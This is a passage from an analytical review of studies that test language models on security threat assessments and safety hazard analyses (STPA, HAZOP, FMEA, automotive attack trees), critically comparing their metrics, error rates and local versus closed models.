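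The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as OpenAI supplied them, both models with retrieval, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. (OpenAI did not yet generally offer fine-tuning for GPT-4.) They fine-tuned on 926 samples and tested on 357 from 58 other scenarios. All five versions ran on OpenAI's servers in late 2023 and early 2024. Far stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do, locally hosted or not. The differences between retrieval and fine-tuning are more likely to apply to current models.

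Human analysts worked through the same test samples. The paper gives their number as two, three or four in different places, but its tables list two: a junior system administrator with 3 years of experience and a cipher operator with 5. Three reviewers with 15 to 45 years of experience then judged all the analyses. The archived analyses served as the answer key, but the reviewers could add a risk to the key if they agreed the original analysts had missed it.

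In the table, precision is the share of reported risks that were real, and recall is the share of real risks that the model or person reported. An analysis is actionable if it lets a reader understand the threat and act on it. The "harmless cases cleared" column is not in the paper but can be calculated from its other figures.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Harmless cases cleared | Actionable | Scenarios with a newly found risk |
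|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 86% | 89% | 89% | unknown | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 46% | 93% | 14% | 83% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5, retrieval | 47% | 47% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 83% | 83% | 98% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 57% | 86% | 49% | 92% | 26% |
| GPT-4, retrieval | 55% | 49% | 92% | 29% | 85% | 37% |

The perfect recall of GPT-3.5 with retrieval is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy counts right answers of both kinds:

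accuracy = (real risks reported + harmless cases cleared) / all cases

This version missed no real risks, but it reported a risk in every case, and more than half of its reports were wrong. We can tell that it never cleared a harmless case because its accuracy and precision match to six decimal places. If it had cleared any, its accuracy would have been higher than its precision. Its perfect recall therefore doesn't show that it could tell real risks from harmless cases.

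### Why fine-tuning and retrieval did well at different things

The fine-tuned model had learned from 135 scenarios which threats and vulnerabilities this company's analysts associate with each situation. The test scenarios came from the same archive, so the model's answers unsurprisingly matched the key in most cases. The same training probably explains why it found no new risks, since a model that has learned to reproduce an archive tends to reproduce its omissions too.

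Its lead in accuracy is also smaller than it appears in the table. Judging by the published ratios, 78% of the cases scored for the fine-tuned model contained a real risk, against 44% for plain GPT-4, even though both were tested on the same samples. The scoring probably covered whatever risks each model listed, which would make these shares differ. Always reporting a risk would have been 78% accurate on the fine-tuned model's cases and 44% accurate on GPT-4's. The fine-tuned model improved on that baseline by about 5 percentage points, and GPT-4 by about 21.

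None of the fine-tuned model's analyses were actionable, probably because of their format. Esposito and colleagues trained it to answer in a fixed, machine-readable form that links each threat to the standard's list. A reader who sees only "untested software applications" still has to work out what to do. The human analysts also scored zero, perhaps because they used a similar format. The other models' advantage over people in actionability may therefore come mostly from writing more.

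Retrieval gave the lowest rate of hallucination, but the researchers defined hallucination narrowly, as naming a threat or vulnerability that is not in the standard's lists or using one entry where another belonged. By this definition, the human analysts hallucinated in about half of the scenarios. Retrieval puts the lists in the model's prompt, so the model can copy the right names even though the standard is not freely available online. But a correctly named threat can still be a false alarm, so retrieval could have both the lowest hallucination rate and a precision below 50%.

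The lists may also explain the new risks, because they gave the model entries that the original analysts had not considered. In 67% of scenarios, GPT-3.5 with retrieval found at least one risk that the reviewers added to the key, and GPT-4 with retrieval did so in 37%. The GPT-3.5 figure must be partly due to volume, since a model that always reports something has more chances to find an omission. The figures also do not show how serious the new risks were. Still, unlike in the forestry study, the models here found risks missing from analyses that experts had finished and clients had accepted.

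One of the two people was a junior administrator, so the fact that they never found a new risk means less. Comparing the models with the reviewers would have been fairer.

The models took between 1 and 21 minutes, and the two human analysts took 148 and 211. Esposito and colleagues put the time saving at up to 92%, but that excludes the review, which took 33 to 50 minutes. A model and a reviewer together would average about 52 minutes, less than a third of the human analysts' average. However, the reviewers only graded the analyses. Correcting one would take longer, especially if half the risks it lists are false.

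### Unsafe commands: the STPA studies

Hazard analysis is a related task in which safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm without an attacker. More researchers have tried language models on this than on security assessments, and many of them used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, the analyst draws the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it at the wrong moment, or stops it too soon or too late. A command that could cause harm in one of these ways is called an unsafe control action. An example for a driverless forwarder is "the controller sends the stop command too late when a person is in the vehicle's path".

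In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested ChatGPT on a very simple system, a water heater. They described three versions of it, each with more parts than the last, and asked 78 yes-or-no questions about the heater's commands. They then each marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but useless, or incorrect.

One of ChatGPT's answers contained the correct conclusion that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but also the false claim that the valve has no effect on the temperature. The incoming water can cool the tank. An analyst who copied the whole answer would record a false reason for a correct conclusion, and that reason could lead to an error in the next row.

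Their most quoted result is that 64% of the answers were useful. An answer counted as useful if it contained at least one useful word, though every answer counted had at least 23. But 59% of all the answers contained something incorrect, so at least 18 of the 78 contained both useful words and errors. Across all the answers, 35% of the words were useful.

The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% for the next and 36% for the most complex, which had only a few valves and an extra feedback loop. This suggests that the model might make even more errors on real machines, though the study used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Diemert and Weber also found that reading a wrong explanation sometimes led them to a new insight. Their marking scheme did not count this benefit, which the forestry experts who wanted a brainstorming partner would have valued.

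Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested ChatGPT-4 on STPA in 2024. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that about half of the unsafe control actions the model generated needed expert correction. Siddique's summary does not distinguish missing details from dangerous mistakes, which take very different amounts of work to correct.

Some corrections concerned entries of the wrong type. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to harm under bad enough conditions. The slides *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describe an attempt to have ChatGPT identify such hazards for a satellite. None of its first suggestions met the definition in the method's handbook. After a correction, it offered entries such as the failure of the satellite's onboard processing unit, which is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. The forestry tool similarly listed a vehicle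 as a function.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the unaided analyses of both ChatGPT and Gemini. The analyses used STPA and a second method that traces how ordinary variations in people's work combine into accidents. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report better results, with high accuracy on real STPA models. Their tool helps engineers complete and trace such a model, which is easier than creating one from scratch.

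How people use the model also matters. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to repeat published expert analyses of an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system. When asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had listed. When experts worked through the steps with it, studying each answer before asking the next question, the result contained everything in the published analysis and more.

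That arrangement also took the most time and skill. Qi and colleagues did not test experts given the same extra time without ChatGPT, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. The published analysis was also fairly easy to improve on, because it listed only four unsafe actions for the brake command.

### HAZOP: similar text, wrong content

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's drawings section by section. It asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature were higher or lower than intended, and records causes, consequences and safeguards. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares a worksheet prepared by experts with those that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Llama produced from one piping diagram and one standard prompt.

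All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid in meaning. Wrong rows can still score high because HAZOP worksheets repeat the same vocabulary. Two rows about high pressure in a vessel might differ only in whether the outlet valve is stuck open or stuck closed, and only the closed valve makes sense as the cause. An evaluator who judges a local model by how closely its text resembles old assessments could therefore approve a tool whose rows are mostly wrong.

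Most of the safeguards were procedures, such as instructions to operators, and few were changes to the equipment. Safety engineers generally prefer equipment changes, such as adding a relief valve, to procedures, such as watching a gauge, so a reviewer would have to add better measures as well as remove bad ones. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate of the four models, only about 13 of those would be usable.

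Siddique reports that Collier and colleagues (2025) found language models adequate at naming product hazards but weak at numerical risk ratings, which matches the forestry experts' complaints. Siddique also reports that *From Hallucinations to Hazards* (Dokas, 2026) found large differences in quality between categories of hazard. These short second-hand accounts need some caution because Siddique's text credits Dokas's paper to Bharadwaj and the HAZOP study by Lee and colleagues to Qi.

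### Failure tables for car software

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* (Hammad, Moro and Taher, 2026) describes a tool that drafts both kinds of analysis, along with tables of failures that spread from one part to another. The tool covers AUTOSAR, a standard automotive software architecture with 128 basic modules. An expert must review and approve every draft.

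The tool addresses the fault that put railways into the forestry assessment. When an engineer asks about a module, the tool discards every passage without that module's exact label, then ranks the rest by similarity. This separates modules with names like CanIf and CanTrcv, which an ordinary similarity search easily confuses. It also checks that the specifications document a connection between two modules before it writes about how a failure might spread between them.

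In a test on 15 complicated modules, the tool identified all 95 documented connections and invented none. This is a good result on a narrow question whose answer could be looked up, but the test did not check whether the failures in the drafts are realistic or the severity ratings correct. The evidence on those points is the opinion of three safety engineers, who found the drafts useful as starting points. Two of the paper's three authors work for Siemens, which sells engineering software.

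Checking against documents also means that the draft will omit any connection missing from the specifications, although a safety analysis should uncover undocumented interactions. The reviewer can spend less time looking for invented connections and more time looking for undocumented ones.

### Why the percentages do not add up to an error rate

These figures measure different things, as the table shows, so they don't establish that language models are right about half the time.

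| Study | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Esposito and colleagues, GPT-4 | 57% | Reported risks that reviewers accepted as real |
| Diemert and Weber | 64% | Answers with at least one useful word |
| Charalampidou and colleagues, cited by Siddique | about 50% | Unsafe control actions that needed correction |
| Lee and colleagues | 19% to 37% | HAZOP scenarios with a valid meaning |
| Hammad and colleagues | 100% | Documented software connections identified |

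A high figure is good in four of the rows but bad in the third. The tasks range from a water heater to a piping diagram, and the units scored range from a whole answer to a single connection. Even the same set of answers can get very different scores depending on what is counted. Diemert and Weber count 64% of their 78 answers as useful, but only 41% of the answers are free of errors.

Studies can also mean different things by "valid". In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), a scenario is valid if it has all the required fields, uses permitted values and matches the requested outcome. A physically impossible scenario could meet those criteria, but Lee and colleagues would presumably have marked it as invalid.

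Siddique argues that safety analysis has no single answer key, because five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for one system. Better definitions would not remove this difficulty. An unexpected robot arm movement may be minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Experts who mark a model's answers also differ in these ways. Qi and colleagues brought in a second team of experts for this reason, and Esposito and colleagues let their reviewers change the answer key.

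Most of these percentages also leave out what the model missed, which can make them misleading. Qi and colleagues found that a prompt written specifically for STPA raised the share of correct unsafe control actions by 6 percentage points compared with a general prompt, but produced on average 1.5 fewer correct ones per command. The reviewer would have had less to correct but a worse analysis. For a safety-critical machine, the number of real hazards missing from the draft matters more than the number of rows the expert has to fix.

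### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Italian experiment or the half-corrected STPA result with the models of 2026. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) did use recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, in an STPA tool. The tool creates an empty slot for each combination of a command and a way it could be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from forgetting a combination. But the model also writes the list of controllers and commands, so any controller it leaves out gets no slots.

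The main results of that study cover coverage, output stability and the tool's response to adversarial prompts, but do not include an expert's count of correct rows. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, and the number alone does not show whether the longer lists are more thorough or more padded. Matching entries by meaning instead of shared words raised the rate of agreement between different models' analyses by 43 to 61 percentage points for most types of entry, so measured agreement depends heavily on the matching method.

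Speed is easier to demonstrate than accuracy. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a process that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. An expert who spent two minutes on each row would need nearly seven hours to review them. If the rows were no better than those Lee and colleagues scored, at least 126 would be invalid. Newer models and a multi-step process may well do better, but Liang and Sin could not check their rows against industrial studies because few are available. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed a model's analysis of a portable water production system for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only one small system.

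Manufacturers are better placed than most researchers to repeat the Italian test because they have their own archives of past assessments. A manufacturer that hosts a model locally could include the confidential ones.

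## Vehicles: attack paths drafted by models, and how open-weight models compare

UAES, a car parts supplier, and Xiaomi's car division already use a language model to draft attack trees in their normal work. They have built a tool called DefenseWeaver into their security software, where it generated more than 8,200 attack trees in three months. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and several security companies developed the tool, which they describe in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*.

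Experts rated DefenseWeaver's output much more favorably than the forestry group rated the output it reviewed. But DefenseWeaver runs on a GPT-4 model from OpenAI, which no manufacturer can host on its own hardware. Several tests from 2026 give some idea of what a team loses by choosing a model it can host.

### From a system description to a risk rating

DefenseWeaver assesses one vehicle function, such as keyless entry, at a time. The user draws or imports a diagram of the components, showing each one's chips, software versions, connections and maintenance ports. The user also writes the threat scenario, which states what the attacker wants, which component they must reach and where they could get in.

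Ordinary program code then traces every route from an entry point to the target and drops the components that lie on none of them. It cuts the routes into pieces, each with one component, its connections and one local goal, so the model never has to read the whole diagram at once. Short inputs would suit a small local model too. (The next section describes a local pipeline that failed because its input was too long.)

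The language model has three roles. As constructor, it lists ways to attack each component and joins them with AND or OR. As assembler, it connects the pieces into one attack tree, sends back pieces that do not fit, and removes methods the user has ruled out, such as cutting a cable. As assessor, it rates the impact and scores each step on the five attack-potential factors from the forwarder example.

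A fixed rule combines the scores. If *s*ᵢₖ is the number of points for factor *k* at step *i*, then

path score = Σₖ maxᵢ *s*ᵢₖ

For each factor, the rule takes the score of the hardest step on the path, then adds up the five scores. If the attacker can choose between paths, the rule uses the easiest one. An engineer can check this by hand, but the rule understates the time needed for attacks with several steps. Four steps of a week each take about a month, which scores 4 points on the standard's scale, but the rule counts only the 1 point for a single week. Long attacks therefore look easier than they are. In a safety assessment, it is better to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, though this can push minor risks up the list.

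The developers gave the assessor retrieval, which supplies the scores that experts assigned to similar attack steps. When they tried retrieval for the constructor, it brought in unsuitable examples, such as parts of an analysis for a different operating system. The forestry tool picked up its railway content in much the same way. The developers instead fine-tuned the constructor using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of parameters. The training examples came from 116 expert-vetted threat scenarios, with over 1,000 partial attack trees. The same scenarios supplied about 5,000 feasibility scores for retrieval.

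The tool also saves finished trees for fine-tuning and retrieval. This lets it learn from corrections, but if a busy reviewer approves a tree with a mistake, that mistake becomes an example for the next tree.

The developers name the model only as "ChatGPT-4" and do not say where it ran. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's parameters, so the model cannot have run on the car makers' own machines. The developers also list fine-tuning settings that a team can normally choose only if it has the parameters, and they do not explain how they set them. Another team would have to guess at part of the set-up and would not know how well an open-weight model would do in GPT-4's place.

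The workload, at least, would not rule out local hosting. The tool used around 300 million tokens in three months, or about 38 per second averaged over day and night, which one good server can handle.

### Eleven paths on four cars

The best evidence for DefenseWeaver comes from penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a real system with the owner's permission. Manufacturers supplied detailed descriptions of four components: the door control units of two cars, a cockpit computer and a keyless entry system. The team wrote one threat scenario for each, used DefenseWeaver to generate the attack trees, and tested paths that it had rated at least medium in feasibility. They report 11 confirmed paths, each with a risk value of 3 or more. The manufacturers and suppliers have since fixed the weaknesses.

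The two door control units show why the detailed input matters. The threat scenario and the route through the car were the same for both, but the tool proposed different attacks because one car had outdated software on the route and the other had an exposed maintenance port. The penetration tests confirmed both. Human experts who analysed the same two cars treated them too similarly and missed the port.

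Of the eleven described as confirmed, only nine worked as attacks. In the other two, the testers connected to a chip, but its built-in protection stopped them from reading the contents. The developers also note that a tree is a high-level guide and may not match the path the testers finally took, so the testers deserve part of the credit.

More seriously, nobody reports how many paths the testers tried without success. The tool is excellent if they tried 12, but if they tried 100, an engineer who follows its suggestions will spend most of her time on paths that fail.

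The developers also tried the tool on a drone and a ship's electronic chart system, without physical tests. For each system, it found the two weaknesses they were looking for, which came from earlier research, and one more that other publications discuss. GPT-4 may have learned about all of these in training. Nobody has published the weaknesses of a new forwarder, so the drone result is weak evidence of how well the tool would work on one.

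### Against seven experts

Seven security experts with 3 to 12 years of experience drew their own attack trees for all six systems. They then scored the tool's trees and one another's from 1 to 4 on five criteria.

| Criterion | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| No repeated paths | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the system description | 3.71 | 2.58 |
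| Minutes per tree | 0.43 | 36.12 |

The developers' detailed figures contradict their claim that the tool equalled or beat the experts on every criterion in all six systems. The tool's trees were more repetitive than the experts' in three of them. The difference is small, and the score for logic matters more, because an attack tree can be detailed and original and still contain steps that don't follow from each other, like the flooded network in the forestry assessment. Here the reviewers found the tool's logic about as good as that of their colleagues.

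The large leads are less convincing because the criteria reward quantity. A tree gets the top mark for novelty if it has more than three unexpected attack methods, and for matching the system if it uses 80% of the information in the description. A program that works through every component will do well on both, while an expert may leave out most components because they don't matter. None of the criteria accounts for attacks that a tree missed, and the developers do not mention hiding from the reviewers which trees came from the tool.

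The time comparison leaves out review time, as the Italian study's did. The tool lets users edit the trees and saves the result, so its developers could probably measure how often and how much engineers correct them. They do not report this, though it would be more informative than the reviewers' marks.

Experts still describe the system, write the threat scenarios, correct the trees and test the paths. The developers acknowledge that the tool depends on the users' scenarios, and they plan to generate these with STRIDE. For now, the tool does not find threats that its users have not thought of, which is what the forestry experts wanted most. For example, it will not draw a tree for jamming the forwarder's satellite signals unless someone writes a scenario about it.

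### Rebuilding four known attacks with eight models

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the main source for a direct comparison of closed and open-weight models on attack paths. It uses four published attacks that security researchers carried out on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. Eight models tried to work out each attack from a description of the car's architecture that left out the make and model.

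The models could also use a knowledge base built from 12,786 known software vulnerabilities and 140 incident reports. Before each test, Pi and colleagues removed the material about the car used in that test. Every model drafted every attack ten times, for a total of 320 runs.

Their main measure, practical feasibility, is a path score. It compares the draft with the real attack step by step, and gives up to 60 points for the steps and 30 for the transitions between them. It takes off up to 20 for impossibilities, such as a message crossing a barrier that would stop it. (The parts add up to 90, although Pi and colleagues report the score out of 100.) For an attack with *N* steps,

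step points = 60 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

where *s* is 1 for a valid step, 0.5 for a partly valid one and 0 for a broken one. Every step after the first broken one also gets 0.

Suppose the real attack has eight steps and the draft gets only one wrong. Its path score is about 19 if the error is in the third step and about 66 if it is in the seventh. The larger penalty for an earlier error is fair from an attacker's point of view, because an attacker can't skip a step. But a reviewer can correct the third step and keep the other seven, so a low path score can make a draft look harder to repair than it is. The other measure, the knowledge score, gives credit for each correct step regardless of earlier errors.

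The memory column in the table is a calculation from the models' published sizes and leaves out the memory for long prompts.

| Model | Path score | Knowledge score | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64.8 | 70.5 | closed |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 56.3 | 62.4 | closed |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9 | 59.3 | closed |
| Qwen3-coder | 48.3 | 52.1 | 15 or 240 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.0 | 54.5 | about 335 GB |
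| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.1 | 48.7 | about 200 GB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.9 | 48.0 | about 60 GB |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.8 | 40.9 | about 10 GB |

The closed models averaged 59.0 on the path score and the open-weight models 39.2. The gap was smaller on the knowledge score, at 64.1 against 48.8. Most of the open-weight models recognised more parts of an attack than they could put together in a working order.

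The gap also depended heavily on the car. The BMW attack consists of fairly general steps that resemble attacks on other cars, and even GPT-OSS-20B scored 55.0 on it. The Jeep attack depends on details of that car's electronics, and the open-weight models scored only between 17.5 and 31.0 on it, while Gemini scored 64.0 and Claude 59.0. GPT-5.2 had the best BMW score but only 40.6 on the Jeep. A driverless forwarder has unusual electronics and few published attacks, so it is probably closer to the Jeep.

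Pi and colleagues attribute the differences between cars to how well the knowledge base covered each attack. But they calculate that coverage from the marks given to the drafts, so it is bound to rise and fall with the scores and can't really explain them. Their comparison of retrieval methods is also evidence against this explanation, because the average path score was about the same with retrieval (46.6) as without it (47.8).

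One possible reason is that the documents were public and the models had already learned much of what they contain. These are also some of the best-known car attacks, and a model could recognise the Jeep from its architecture even without the name. Retrieval could help far more with a manufacturer's internal specifications, which no model has seen, but the experiment did not test this.

### Good at both ends, weak in the middle

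Of the drafts, 95% were at least partly right about how an attacker gets in, and 99% about what finally happens to the vehicle. They did much worse on the stages between. Only 15% were at least partly right about how the attacker runs their own code inside the car, and 33% about how the attacker then controls it from outside. Those stages depend on software specific to the car, which reports about other cars don't describe.

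Pi and colleagues therefore recommend the tool for listing threats and sketching attack paths, but leave the feasibility ratings to experts. DefenseWeaver has the model rate feasibility itself. This may be partly justified because the manufacturers in that study supplied much more detailed descriptions than the public reports behind GARAGE. However, nobody has checked the model's ratings against independent ones.

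Reviewers would also have to look for invented details. In 77% of the drafts, at least one element had no basis, such as a vulnerability number or network protocol that does not exist. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.2, at 52.5%, and highest for Qwen3-coder, at 95%. Yet Qwen3-coder has the best path score of the open-weight models, and Pi and colleagues suggest it for companies whose systems have no outside connection. A program can catch some invented details by looking up every vulnerability number in the public database.

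Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the drafts, although it was also one of the models being compared and ranked first. For two of the four cars, Pi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini score the drafts. The rank correlations between judges ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, where 1 means the same order, so the ranking probably did not depend on Claude being the judge. But all three judges are closed models. Human experts agreed on the reference attacks, but apparently none of them scored a draft.

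Pi and colleagues give a margin of error of about ±6 points, which accounts for variation between repeated runs on the same four cars, dating from 2014 to 2018, but not for how results might differ on other cars. The gap between closed and small open-weight models is large enough to hold despite this added uncertainty. It remains unclear whether DeepSeek is better than Llama on attack paths.

### Simpler tasks on local hardware

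All eight models in GARAGE ran on outside servers. In *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Generating Structured Threat Information for Autonomous Vehicle Vulnerabilities*, Erfan, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ran 11 open-weight models locally, on a server with four 48-gigabyte graphics cards. They gave the models short public descriptions of 183 vehicle vulnerabilities. The models had to turn each description into a structured record of the things involved (such as the product, the flaw and the attacker), the relationships between them, the type of weakness and the attack techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue.

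They scored most of this with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a model can't do well by reporting everything or only what is obvious. For attack techniques, the researchers calculated the share of vulnerabilities where the model found every correct technique. The table gives each model's best result when the prompt included instructions and five solved examples.

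| Model | Things | Relationships | Weakness type | All techniques found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 16% |
| Lily-CyberSecurity-7B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Phi-4 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 22% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 30% |

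A model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, can identify the product and the flaw almost as well as one with 70 billion. Models differ more in how well they connect the two. These connections matter most for a risk assessment because an attack path is a series of them. Above about 30 billion parameters, larger models were no better at making connections, and Lily's cybersecurity training did not make up for its small size.

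Qwen3-Coder-30B scored at most 0.03 on weakness types without examples or instructions, and 0.99 with solved examples. However, Erfan and colleagues chose the examples by their similarity in description, weakness type and attack pattern, and a newly discovered vulnerability has no recorded weakness type or attack pattern yet. If the selection used the correct answers for the test item, the examples gave away part of the solution, and the scores overstate how well the model would do in practice.

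They also split the job among several agents, as the forestry group plans to do. This raised Gemma-4-31B's score for things to 0.91 but cut its score for relationships from 0.61 to 0.39. Codestral, another open-weight model, also scored lower on relationships with several agents than alone (0.43 against 0.55). An agent that sees only its own part of the job can miss how the parts connect, which may be why DefenseWeaver has an assembler that can send pieces back. Splitting the work among several copies of a weak local model will not necessarily improve the results.

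### When ticking every box beats the model

The smallest models struggled with an even simpler task. The forestry worksite relies on a 5G network, and *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested whether eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters could sort six threats to such networks into the six STRIDE categories. A threat can belong to several categories, so the task requires 36 yes-or-no decisions. The study tested 52 configurations, varying the model, the examples, the prompt format and whether the model always chose its most probable next token.

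Their main measure is a penalised F1, which lowers the score for unusable answers such as an empty reply or an invented category:

penalised F1 = F1 × (1 − share of invalid answers)

When the models always output the most probable token, the best result was 69%, from Llama 3.1 8B with examples. Models built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55%, the Llama 3 8B group 50%, the 3-billion group 36% and the 1-billion group 39%. Larger models did better overall, but the smallest models beat some three times their size. Models with extra training in telecommunications or security did not consistently beat the general models they came from.

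Ticking every category for every threat would give a precision of 39%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 56%, because the answer key has 14 correct categories among the 36 decisions. Only 3 of the 26 configurations that always took the most probable token had a higher F1. The 1-billion-parameter model came close to ticking everything in one configuration, where it ticked 29 of the 30 boxes in its valid answers.

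The descriptions should have made the task easy. One gives all three correct categories by stating that eavesdropping can lead to information disclosure, and further to spoofing and tampering. However, with only six threats, one changed decision can move the score by a couple of points. The models were also old for a 2026 test, as the general ones date from 2024. Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that larger models help, but not reliably enough for threat modelling.

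Closed models had made mistakes on the same six threats a year earlier. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the names of the threats. The models nearly always classed eavesdropping as information disclosure alone, and missed that an attacker could replay what they had overheard. Missing such knock-on effects is a serious fault in safety work because the harm often comes two or three steps after the first intrusion.

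Another of the models' apparent errors is debatable. All five classed the impersonation of a network function as spoofing, but the answer key lists only information disclosure because it is written from the user's point of view. Many security engineers would also call this spoofing, and AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy say the key may not be the only correct one. A team that tests a local model against the team's own past assessments will face the same problem, and should have someone read the disagreements before counting them as errors.

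### Open weights on the hardware a team has

The server that Erfan and colleagues used has 192 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than most engineering departments own. At 4 bits per parameter, it could not hold DeepSeek-V3.2, and Llama 4 Maverick would be slightly too large. Qwen3-coder comes in versions with 30 billion and 480 billion parameters, and only the smaller would fit. Pi and colleagues name the model but not its size, so a team can't assume that the version it can host would score 48.3.

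The GPT-OSS models, the two in GARAGE that certainly fit on such a server, scored lowest. Their average path score is about 32, compared with 59 for the closed models. The usual comparison of open with closed models gives a gap of 20 points, but a team limited to these two faces a gap of about 27. GPT-OSS-20B, the only one that clearly runs on an ordinary workstation, trails the closed models by 29 points.

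Cost doesn't justify accepting this, since the most expensive model in GARAGE cost less than ten cents per run, while a server with four professional graphics cards costs tens of thousands of dollars. The reason to host locally is confidentiality, so it makes sense to ask which parts of an assessment are confidential. A team could use a closed model for general questions, such as how satellite spoofing works, and keep the forwarder's specifications for the local model. Someone would still have to make sure that the general questions don't reveal the product's weak points.

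Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, both estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general. These estimates compare the best models of each kind, so they apply to a manufacturer only if it can run the best open-weight model. The GARAGE scores can't be converted into a lag in months, because the models differ in age. Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, the GPT-OSS models in August and GPT-5.2 in December. Age therefore explains some of the gap in GARAGE, but not all of it, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also came out in December 2025 and scored 42.0.

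Teams add to the lag when they keep a model after better ones have appeared, and a company that has approved a tool for safety work will be slow to change it. How quickly the company can switch models depends partly on how it adapted the old one. A retrieval store works with any new model, but LoRA weights work only with the model they were trained for, so a tool built like DefenseWeaver must be fine-tuned and tested again each time its model is replaced.

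## Automatic checks before the expert reads: a health data company and a vehicle TARA reviewer

A program can look up vulnerability numbers and detect when a threat in the table has no attack path, so neither job needs an expert. Two groups have built checks like these into systems that use a language model. Gupta and colleagues use six agents on a local machine to assess a small company, and ordinary code checks every reference the agents give. *LLM-Assisted TARA*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, describes a tool that checks vehicle assessments after people have finished them.

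### Six agents and one shared record

The company analyses health data for a group of American hospitals. It has 15 employees, none in a security job, and it rated its own security maturity at 2 out of 10. A consultant would charge $15,000 to $50,000 for an assessment. The system worked from the company's answers to a questionnaire.

Gupta and colleagues first gave the whole questionnaire to a single model. Each section of the result looked reasonable, but the sections contradicted one another. The model rated a threat as highly likely although it had called the related weakness "adequately mitigated" two pages earlier, and its recommendations ignored budget limits that it had noted at the start. The researchers then split the work among four agents and finally six:

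- The intake agent turns the questionnaire into a profile of the company, its systems and the laws that apply to it.
- The threat agent picks the three or four threats that are plausible for this company.
- The control agent works at the same time and judges whether the existing protections would hold.
- The scoring agent combines the two results into a list of risks, with a likelihood and an impact for each.
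- The recommendation agent proposes measures.
- The report agent writes everything up and looks for contradictions.

The paper's abstract also lists asset mapping as a stage, but it is not the main task of any of these six agents. That may be acceptable for an office with a few cloud services, but it would be a serious gap for a machine, since the worst error in the forestry document began in the asset list.

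In an ordinary chain, each agent sees only what the previous one passes on. An early version of the recommendation agent did not receive the company profile, so it proposed measures that a company without IT staff could not carry out. The researchers replaced the chain with a single record that every agent can read and add to. The agents write in JSON, a text format with named fields, so a later agent can read a risk score directly instead of searching for it in prose. A program checks that each entry has the required form.

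Gupta and colleagues credit the shared record with the largest improvement in quality. They saw this while building the system and acknowledge that they never ran the three designs (one model, a chain, a shared record) on the same input. A shared record can also spread errors further, because all later agents can see a false entry in the company profile.

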